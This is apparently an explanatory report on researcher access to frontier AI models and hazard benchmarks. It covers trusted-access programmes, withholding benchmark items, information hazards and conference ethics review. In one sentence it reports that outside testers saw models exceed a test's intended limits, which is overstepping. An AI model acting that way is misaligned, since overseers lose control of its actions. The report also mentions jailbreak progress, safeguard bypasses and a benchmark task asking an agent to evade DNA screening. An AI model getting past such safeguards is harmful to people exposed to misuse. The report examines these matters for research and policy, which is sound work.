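The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, provide computing power, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and tell officials about serious bypasses. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability the bypass adds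 beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on added ability.

The case also affected other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order earlier that month had asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which would leave the public knowing less about what government testers learned.

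### What trusted access unlocks

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run them for cybersecurity, and Anthropic announced one for biology when it launched Fable 5.

| Programme | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Verified adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on older models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
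| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other enterprises | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply | Advanced hacking abilities on Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and others |
| Anthropic's biology programme, as announced in June 2026 | A small number of researchers at life-science organisations | Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with those for hacking |

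OpenAI allows Daybreak users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell or share their access or build it into a product for customers. Users approved for Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Users also have to switch Daybreak on, so a researcher who forgot would be testing the model with its ordinary safeguards.

An individual applying to OpenAI's programme needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. Individuals can't apply for Red. A doctoral student working alone could therefore study GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but could use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards. OpenAI has application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments, but none specifically for universities.

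According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use that model. Anthropic also requires customers of its most capable models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days to check for misuse, which could be awkward for research groups whose prompts contain unpublished hazardous material.

These programmes were designed for people who want to use a model's abilities rather than measure its dangers. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, and Anthropic describes its biology programme as a way to speed up medical research and find new treatments. A team testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen needs the same unlocked model as a drug designer, but isn't developing a treatment. Approval doesn't guarantee a usable test, since models can still refuse many requests from verified users, as happened to the MobileCybench team.

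### When approved users lose access

OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August 2026 because it believed defenders had little time left to prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026). Around 19 August, some approved users found that they had lost access.

Three users described problems with their access in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One had been approved for more than a month and lost access without warning. Support staff blamed a technical problem and advised the user to apply again. The new application failed, and the staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the result. Support told another user that it could not explain the decision.

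OpenAI later said it had fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and wrote, "This was our error". The wording suggests that the fault may have given some people access without a proper check, which would explain why reapplying does not guarantee approval. OpenAI has not published the number of accounts involved.

OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a researcher who fails one by mistake has no real way to appeal. These rules are better evidence of the problem than the three forum posts, which don't show how many researchers were affected or whether any were in the middle of a study. A group can reduce the risk by applying as an organisation, since the reported fault affected individual accounts.

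### How dependence can shape the evidence

A company that controls access can influence a study by choosing the evaluators, the model version and the dates, and by asking for confidentiality, even if it never alters the results. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 evaluations itself and invited outsiders to test various versions. METR's heavily redacted study of AI's effect on research at Anthropic shows how confidentiality can limit what readers learn, even when the evaluators are independent.

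Selective publication would be especially damaging. If a company commissioned four independent evaluations, each with a 20% chance of missing a real danger (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A company that could choose which evaluation to publish would therefore have a reassuring one more often than not, even if every evaluator worked honestly. A public register that listed each evaluation before it started would make selective publication much harder.

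Researchers can also face indirect pressure. A group that embarrasses a company may worry about getting access to its next model, and a group that receives free credits could lose them. Some studies, such as ExploitGym, have company employees among their authors. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, but readers should still know who paid, who chose the model version and whether the company could review the paper before publication.

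Invited evaluators sometimes report unwelcome results. In a brief first round of testing before Fable 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. More than 1,000 hours of work in a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic published this at launch. The episode suggests that outside testing is not only for show, but it also makes the short testing period harder to defend.

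### The companies' reasons

The companies' best argument for restricting access is the risk of misuse. A model without safeguards that helps a researcher test an attack would also help a criminal carry one out, and companies can't reliably tell the two apart from an application form. Even honest testers can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits. Such incidents are a good reason to require secure test environments, but they don't explain why a company should choose who is qualified to run them.

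Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract its abilities. Benchmarks also send large numbers of automated queries, so a filter meant to stop copying could flag academics. Full access to a model's weights would put far more at risk than queries do, so trade secrets are a much better reason to limit white-box access than to deny a university group a few thousand queries.

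Staff time is the most ordinary constraint on access. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of employees working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner. Checking applicants and supporting outside studies would require some of the same employees. But companies set their own release dates, so they are partly responsible for the shortage.

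### Legal protection, credits and computing

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed the best-known legal remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They also asked for protection from account suspensions, because a researcher who probes a model's safeguards can look like someone trying to misuse it.

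Both promises would help people who already have an account, but they would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June or provided access to a model that a company offers only to selected partners. Companies have adopted narrower arrangements. Anthropic, for example, now invites security researchers to submit possible bypasses of Fable 5's hacking safeguards through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. This gives researchers an approved way to report one kind of finding, but Anthropic still reviews the submissions.

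Money is a separate obstacle, since a single large evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits, but they are for defenders. Company credits also make researchers dependent on the company, unless somebody else decides who receives them. Shared public computing avoids this problem, and the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024, the National AI Research Resource. It can pay for experiments on open-weight models, but public computing can't give researchers access to closed ones.

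### Evaluators inside companies

Placing evaluators inside a company could solve some problems that querying its models can't. They could read internal test records, question staff and examine a model before release without the weights leaving the company. So far, evaluators have needed an invitation, as did the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's June commitments apply to government testers and do not mention academics.

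Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Fixed terms, outside funding and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce that risk. The right to publish matters most, because evaluators who can't report the dangers they find do little to help anyone outside the company.

### Access duties in law

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to such a guarantee. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their riskier models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for responsible testing, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

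That combines a version of the safe harbour with access, and it would address many of the researchers' complaints. But signing is voluntary, and each company writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. A company can also withhold this access for a model it judges no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

In the United States, the June executive order gives government agencies, but not universities, early access. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that proposes mandatory independent audits of frontier developers. These audits would stop a company from refusing all outside scrutiny, but they would not by themselves let an academic choose a question, test a model and publish the answer.

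## Withholding, redacting and restricting hazard benchmarks

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities decide how much of each test to publish. They withhold material to keep the answers out of models' training data and to keep dangerous information from people who might misuse it.

Gray Swan publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private "so they stay out of training data". Some of these benchmarks concern chemical and biological weapons, so publishing their items could also spread hazardous information. Public answers can also compromise studies with human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped using Humanity's Last Exam early and collected more data on the other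 tests.

A measure that serves one purpose may do nothing for the other.

| Measure | Keeps answers out of training data | Keeps dangerous information from misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping items private | Yes, unless they leak | Yes, unless they leak |
| Adding a marker string | Only if developers look for it | No |
| Redacting details | Only for the parts removed | Yes, if readers can't work out what is missing |
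| Giving access only to vetted users | Yes, if they keep the items secure | Yes, if the vetting works |
| Delaying release | Until the release date | Only if the danger falls in the meantime |

A marker string is a unique sequence of characters that researchers put in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files. The string does not stop people from reading the files and misusing them.

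Withheld benchmark questions aren't completely private, because researchers testing a closed model have to send them to the company's servers, and the company could keep them.

### What benchmark teams have released

| Benchmark | Public | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 questions and the code | Sensitive and export-controlled material |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Results | Questions |
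| ABC-Bench | Task descriptions, scoring criteria and results | The Screening Evasion prompt |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Two example tasks and overall results | The full set of 107 tasks |
| BioDisclose | Sanitised templates, code and overall results | Unredacted high-risk prompts and the most detailed answers |
| ExploitBench | Code, containers and transcripts from public models | Transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview |

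WMDP is the most open of the biology tests because its questions cover milder knowledge related to the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues argue that private tests hold back research on reducing misuse. Researchers working on unlearning, for example, need a shared test to check whether their methods remove hazardous knowledge. The team removed material covered by US export controls and left out extra questions about releasing a pandemic agent.

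That approach is harder to apply to the Virology Capabilities Test, which is valuable because it covers the practical problems a virologist would face. Milder questions would be safer to publish but would reveal less about whether a model could help with those problems.

For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues withhold only the prompt for Screening Evasion, the task that asks an agent to get a DNA sequence past suppliers' checks. They justify publishing the rest partly by arguing that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. This argument holds for the two routine tasks but not for Screening Evasion, which has no published method and most needs a justification. Withholding its prompt was sensible, although the paper still describes the task's goal and how the team scored it.

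Wintermute and colleagues restrict the full BioSecBench-Refusal set, citing accepted biosecurity practice. That is a good reason to restrict the hazardous tasks, but a less convincing one for the routine tasks, which come from published research. Contamination is a better reason to keep the routine tasks private, since a developer could train a model to accept them without improving its judgement about others. With only two tasks public, outsiders can't check whether the rest are fair examples of routine and hazardous work.

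Zhu and colleagues have a more detailed policy for BioDisclose, which grades how much technical detail a model gives away. They can generally share refusals and answers limited to general concepts after a routine check. They may redact answers with partial technical detail, and they withhold complete procedures from public release. They can publish the grade for every answer without the answer, so other researchers can repeat the statistics but need access to the restricted text to judge whether an answer deserved its grade.

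Applicants for that access should state their research purpose, institutional affiliation and plans for handling the data. Approved users must agree not to redistribute the material and may receive only the part they need.

ExploitBench is much more open. Lee and Brumley published the code and containers because they built the test from old flaws that already had fixes. They also report that, as far as they could confirm, the models produced no attacks on unknown flaws. The preprint's open-science appendix still contains the venue's instructions instead of a statement, so it doesn't explain why Mythos Preview's transcripts are missing. The reason could be safety or the terms on which Anthropic provided the model.

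### How true information can cause harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can do harm too, but the definition excludes it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, distinguished several ways in which the harm can happen:

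- **Data hazard:** Specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard:** A general idea is enough, because a capable group can work out the details. Knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible, for instance, makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building one.
- **Attention hazard:** Someone draws attention to a particularly dangerous possibility that is already public.

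Attackers have many options and don't know which would work best. When experts publicly concentrate on one threat, they create an attention hazard by reducing the number of options an attacker has to consider. The better they identify society's greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Discussing something can therefore do harm even if it is already on the internet.

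Redaction can remove dangerous data from a paper, but it is much less effective at keeping the paper from spreading dangerous ideas or drawing attention to them. BioDisclose, for example, can leave out every hazardous detail and still show which models disclose the most hazardous information. Companies can use this comparison to find safeguards that need work, and attackers to choose which model to try first. The added risk in this case is probably small, since an attacker could learn much the same by trying a few chatbots.

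Attempts at secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an effort to hide information may conclude that the information is valuable. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, and the book then became a bestseller. A benchmark team faces a milder version of this problem when it announces exactly which item was too dangerous to publish.

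Bostrom did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. The categories can help a team notice a risk, but they aren't enough to decide whether to publish.

The paper on the novice-uplift trial acknowledged that its main result, a measure of how much AI helps novices with biology, could draw attention to a lower barrier to misuse. The researchers published it under a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that concealment would hide a rapidly changing risk and hold back work on governance, training and access controls. They reported overall results and left out instructions that someone could follow.

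This is a reasonable defence. Anthropic had already reported notable uplift from Claude models in its own trials, so the general idea was not new. Officials and companies need numbers to decide how strong safeguards should be, while an attacker gains little from learning the average improvement. The defence would be much weaker for a paper that listed the prompts and models that worked best on each dangerous task.

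### The dispute over openness

The scientific case for openness is that outsiders can repeat a study and find its mistakes. Researchers found the grading faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified because they could examine the tasks and graders. Similar faults in a restricted hazard benchmark could go unnoticed for years. Supporters of restriction can reply that vetted reviewers could check the benchmark. This would work if an independent body chose the reviewers, but a benchmark team that approves each request could turn away its critics.

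Open release also helps researchers at poorer institutions, who may have no secure storage, no legal staff to negotiate an agreement and no contacts on the team that owns the test. Independent researchers face even more difficulty when owners ask applicants for an institutional affiliation. However, restriction does not always narrow access. If the owner hosts the tool, a small laboratory can use it without buying the hardware, provided somebody pays to maintain the service.

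Open tests also benefit defenders. Lee and Brumley suggest that software maintainers could use ExploitBench's steps to decide which bug reports are urgent. If an agent can quickly turn a reported flaw into control of a program, that flaw needs attention before one that only causes a crash.

An open test with an automatic grader can also help someone train a model to hack better. Lee and Brumley discuss this use and argue that their fixed checks would give a more reliable training signal than an AI judge. They do not reserve any flaws for testing only. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore use the environment to improve an open-weight model's attacks, even though all the flaws in it have been patched. That risk comes from the tasks and grader together, so removing a few sensitive details would not address it.

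The main argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible. A team can release a withheld file later, but it can't recover every copy of a published one. Wrongly publishing can also do far more harm than wrongly withholding. Suppose that publishing a set of prompts brings research benefits worth 1 unit, and that a resulting attack would do 10,000 units of harm (both figures are invented). Publication is then worthwhile only if the chance of causing an attack is below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure such a small probability, so two careful teams could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

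When several teams have the same dangerous result, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them whether it gets published. If there are five teams, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe to publish, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Teams can reduce the risk by consulting one another before any of them publishes.

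Supporters of openness can answer that delaying publication is also risky, because in the meantime companies may release models without fixing the problem and attackers may discover it anyway. This argument is strongest when defenders can act on the information quickly, and weak when the only immediate use of a detail is to cause harm.

The two sides disagree less about whole benchmarks than their general arguments suggest. A team can usually publish its methods, scoring code and overall results while restricting a few prompts and answers. The hardest cases are tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, where the sensitive questions are most of what another researcher would need to repeat the study.

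### Why security and biology have different norms

Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's developer, wait for a fix and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise ignore the report, and publication helps users understand why they need to update. The system works because someone can usually repair the product, so it works less well for devices that nobody updates.

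Biologists also have a strong tradition of open publication, but a vaccine may take months or years to develop and distribute, and a pathogen could spread in the meantime. Publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous could therefore create a risk that lasts much longer than the risk from an ordinary software flaw, which an update can fix.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how hard it was to restrict work after it was done. In December 2011, US government biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of two papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The advisers reversed their position in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers later appeared in full. Redaction was difficult partly because there was no workable system for giving the details only to scientists who needed them.

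Wittmann and colleagues combined the two traditions in a 2025 *Science* paper. The Microsoft-led team used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and found that DNA suppliers' screening software missed some of the resulting sequences. As security researchers would, the team worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing. The fix did not catch everything, so the team also restricted sensitive data and code. Researchers who want this material to check the work must apply to an outside nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which reviews requests and grants access in tiers according to the hazard.

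### Tiered access to biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tiers for the data used to train biological AI models. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) are based on what an AI system could learn from newly created data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering.

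| Level | What an AI system could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data and needs no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection |
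| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or better evade immunity |

Some evidence that training data matters comes from two models whose developers left out viral data. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when trained without viral proteins. The genome model Evo 2, trained without viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the researchers who proposed BDL trained Evo 2 further on human-virus sequences, it became better at predicting other human-virus sequences and variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Leaving data out of the original training therefore offers limited protection if users can obtain the data and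 train the model on it later.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive data. Approved researchers send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. The system would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, but training a large AI model inside one would take far more computing power.

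Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a scientific weakness in their proposal. It assumes that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour is especially important, yet some models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new experimental data will achieve less. They call for tests of this that add and remove particular kinds of data. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because delays in sharing it could lead to deaths.

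Access controls can also apply to finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. The proposal divides biological AI tools into four risk levels, with checks on users that range from none to documentation of each project and oversight by the user's institution.

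The post's main objection is that most promotion committees would probably not value a restricted release as they do open-source software, which itself took years to earn credit. The laboratory would also have to keep paying to host the tool. Funders could address both problems by paying for hosting and recognising restricted releases. Without that support, a laboratory that follows the proposal would take on both burdens while others gained most of the safety benefit.

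### The bioRxiv study

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material biologists already publish. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share work before peer review, and narrowed them to 2,361 by searching for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000 from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It repeated the scoring three times, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

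They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers the model scored, or 23%. If the same share applied to the other papers that passed the keyword search, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the papers originally collected.

Even those papers are not necessarily dangerous. One criterion covers any research on a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, so ordinary work on influenza or COVID-19 could qualify. The researchers did not read the methods sections, where most usable detail would appear, or have people check the results on a large scale. They present the flags as signs that information is available, not as evidence that anyone could use it.

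The scores were also unreliable. GPT-4.1's agreement with itself across the three runs ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The share of flagged papers therefore depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

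Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors could declare sensitive content when posting a paper, and that journals could publish abstracts openly but give detailed methods only to verified researchers. These measures would be easier to defend than automatic blocking because the scores vary so much. But the team also says it is releasing its annotated dataset so that others can check the work. If the scores are accurate, the dataset would direct readers to the papers with the most sensitive content, an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

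## How conferences review papers that could be misused

A conference can ask authors to discuss how others might misuse their work, require changes before publication, or reject the paper. This review may be the first formal outside check on a university group's dangerous-capability study, and it often comes after the results are public.

### One paper's route through NeurIPS

Suppose a university team has built a benchmark of attacks on hospital networks (an invented example) and submits it to the evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS. In 2026 the timetable was:

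| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 May | The team submits the paper, checklist, data and code |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviewers assess the paper and may flag an ethical concern |
| 6 to 20 July | Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers |
| 22 July to 3 August | The team sees the reviews, responds and discusses them |
| 24 September | The conference announces its decision |

The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit it without reviewing them, but it tells authors that answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. In the 2026 template, Question 11 asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models that have a high risk of misuse. An author can truthfully answer "yes" even if the safeguards are weak.

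A reviewer worried about the hospital benchmark can tick "Safety and security", one of eight categories of major concern on the main review form. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines for the track, NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag a paper only if it seems to breach the code of ethics and they aren't confident enough to judge the problem or suggest a remedy. Reviewers are supposed to deal with clear problems themselves. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS gives the example of a paper that doesn't discuss dual use, the potential for the same method to serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The reviewer should report this to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, and the authors may have to revise the paper or submit it elsewhere.

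Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, volunteers who nominate themselves and take up to five papers each. They can recommend changes but can't reject papers. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but NeurIPS says in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that this is rare and reserved for gross violations. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

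The hospital team would more likely have to make changes. Under the code of ethics, authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, so the chairs could ask the team to show that it had warned the software's developers. The code also bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. That rule would rarely stop a dangerous-capability study, because the goal of such a study is to measure a risk, even if its contents would help an attacker. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after accepting it and revoke its publication.

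NeurIPS has changed its rules several times. It required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with the checklist in 2021. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, it still expected every submission to discuss potential negative effects on society. The 2026 handbook tells authors to consider such effects but doesn't require a separate section on them. Dataset papers, however, now need more documentation, on matters such as known biases, intended uses and social impact. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset that lacks the required information.

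### How one team described its precautions

*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a plain-English request into a correct command for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of hacking and security tools. The dataset has 8,504 pairs of requests and commands covering 1,642 tools. The paper includes a completed NeurIPS checklist, in which the team answered "yes" to the question on safeguards.

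Its justification cites an appendix that describes a licence forbidding commercial use, a statement that the benchmark is for research only, and guidelines for responsible use. Anyone can download the data and code, so these precautions would not stop someone who ignored them.

The team's main defence is that the benchmark adds little danger. The commands come from public documentation, and each example is a single command rather than a chain of steps in an attack. The team concludes in the appendix that the benchmark does not directly introduce new security threats. This argument is reasonable for the commands themselves, but it does not cover the data's use for training. The team trained a small open-weight model on part of the dataset. In tests without a list of tools or documentation to consult, training raised the model's rate of exactly correct commands from 19.7% to 32.2%. Defenders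 also use many of the tools, and writing one correct command is far from carrying out an attack. Still, a reviewer could reasonably have asked the team to discuss how that result bears on misuse.

Because of the checklist, the team wrote down its reasoning, and readers can challenge it. But a reader who saw only the "yes" answer would learn almost nothing about how strong the safeguards were.

### How other conferences differ

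ICML based its 2024 author guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society (ICML, 2024). Since that year it has also required an impact statement in each paper. Authors who see nothing specific to discuss can use a stock sentence that ICML supplies. This saves time for a paper on pure theory, but it also makes it easy to avoid discussing the risks of a more dangerous paper. ICLR asks all participants to follow a code of ethics, which includes a duty to avoid harm. It encourages authors to write an ethics statement but doesn't require one.

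Conferences on language technology use a shared review system called ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers who flag a paper for ethical concerns have to justify the flag, and ethics chairs screen the flagged papers before assigning any for a full ethics review. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags burden the system and can hold back valuable research. The system's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. This definition suits unusual experiments better than common ones, because once many groups publish hacking benchmarks, another one falls within the norms even if models have become much better at using its contents.

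FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, comes closer to specialist review. Its programme chairs first examine a flagged paper to confirm the concern, and FAccT (2026) lets them add reviewers who work in the relevant area. For the hospital benchmark, such a reviewer could be someone who has run a hospital's network.

Security conferences ask more of authors because security papers often describe working attacks. USENIX Security has required a discussion of ethics in every submission since 2025 and has a committee that examines difficult cases. It expects authors to consider whom the research and its publication could harm, and to report flaws to those who can fix them. It also expects authors to share their data and code or explain why they can't. These rules suit a benchmark of software flaws better than a biology test, because developers can't patch biological hazards.

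### What the figures show

The NeurIPS programme chairs reported that 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted to the 2020 conference received an ethics review. They rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made satisfactory changes. The figures predate the current procedure and cover every kind of ethical concern, so they don't show how NeurIPS treats studies of dangerous capabilities.

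Outsiders can't produce newer figures by counting published reviews, because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. The published reviews would leave out criticism that authors preferred to keep private, as well as reviews of most rejected papers.

The outcome of an ethics review also shouldn't depend on which volunteer reads the paper. NeurIPS could measure how often ethics reviewers agree by sending the same flagged papers to two separate groups. It already runs randomised experiments on its review process, and the one planned for 2026 tests how reviewers use language models.

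Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all the papers at NeurIPS 2020 and examined, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. They concluded that requirements to write these statements need better incentives and clearer guidance. Authors may be vague about a serious risk because they worry that describing it in detail would get their paper flagged. NeurIPS tries to counter this by telling reviewers to reward candour about harms.

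### Late review and missing expertise

NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint before or during review. If the hospital team did so in May, anyone could have read about its methods for more than four months before the decision.

Companies may also adopt a test before a conference has reviewed it. Liu and colleagues presented ABC-Bench at ICML in 2026. The benchmark includes the task of getting a DNA sequence past suppliers' checks. AI developers had already reported results on its tasks in 2025, so the conference could improve the paper's account of the risks but could not decide whether the benchmark should exist.

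Conference reviewers are mostly experts in machine learning, but the hazard in a paper may lie in virology or network security. The rule for flagging papers makes this worse because it relies on reviewers to recognise when a question is beyond them, and a reviewer who doesn't notice the danger has no reason to ask for help. NeurIPS gives dataset reviewers two examples of papers that need an ethics review, one about privacy and consent and the other about child safety. Neither would help a reviewer recognise a dangerous laboratory detail.

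Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a subtle biological hazard (these figures are invented). The chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Adding a specialist with a 70% chance would raise this to 80%. One specialist would raise the chance much more than several extra generalists, but only if the conference sent the paper to the specialist without waiting for a generalist to flag it.

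### When a conference requires release

The NeurIPS code of ethics recommends controlled access for models with a high risk of misuse, but the rules of the evaluations and datasets track require benchmark datasets to be public. Authors can keep a dataset behind a private link during review, but if they don't make it public afterwards, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings.

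The track allows exceptions. According to its 2026 answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS accepts restricted access if it is necessary for the public good and the procedure is open to a large section of the public, fast, and guaranteed to last for many years. The example it gives is PhysioNet, a medical archive that admits anyone who learns and accepts its rules for handling patient data. A biosecurity team could probably show that restricting access is necessary for the public good, but it would struggle to keep the procedure open to a large section of the public, because vetting is meant to keep most people out.

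Authors may also keep part of a dataset private to prevent contamination, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution. A hacking benchmark that withholds a few tasks can meet this requirement. A test like the Virology Capabilities Test can't withhold its hazardous questions and still meet it, because those questions are the main contribution. A team with such a test could publish harmless substitutes, choose another venue, or release more than it thinks safe.

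Even confidential review spreads the material a little, since NeurIPS requires authors to give reviewers and area chairs access to the data. This is harmless for most datasets, but with a list of detailed questions about pathogens, the conference would be sending sensitive material to volunteers it had not chosen with such material in mind.

### Whether review changes what authors do

Defenders of the current system can reply that it should not be judged by how many papers it rejects. Authors know the review questions before they submit, so they may remove a dangerous detail, notify a company or restrict access to a file before a reviewer sees the paper. If the questions have this effect, few papers will need to be rejected.

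There is some evidence that checklists lead authors to revise their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS in which a language model checked authors' answers to the conference's checklist before submission. In a survey, 35 authors described specific changes they had made or planned. However, the trial could not establish that the assistant caused changes in the submitted papers, and the feedback covered 15 questions, mostly on topics such as reproducibility and licensing. Of the 52 respondents who commented on problems, 20 said the feedback was inaccurate and 14 found it too strict. The study supports the claim that prompting helps some authors improve their papers, but it is weak evidence that asking about safeguards prevents misuse.

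Publishing their checklist answers could give authors a stronger reason to take the checklist seriously. NeurIPS publishes the answers for accepted papers, and the main language-technology conferences began doing so with EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Other researchers can then compare a team's promises with what it released.

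### Specialist panels and earlier review

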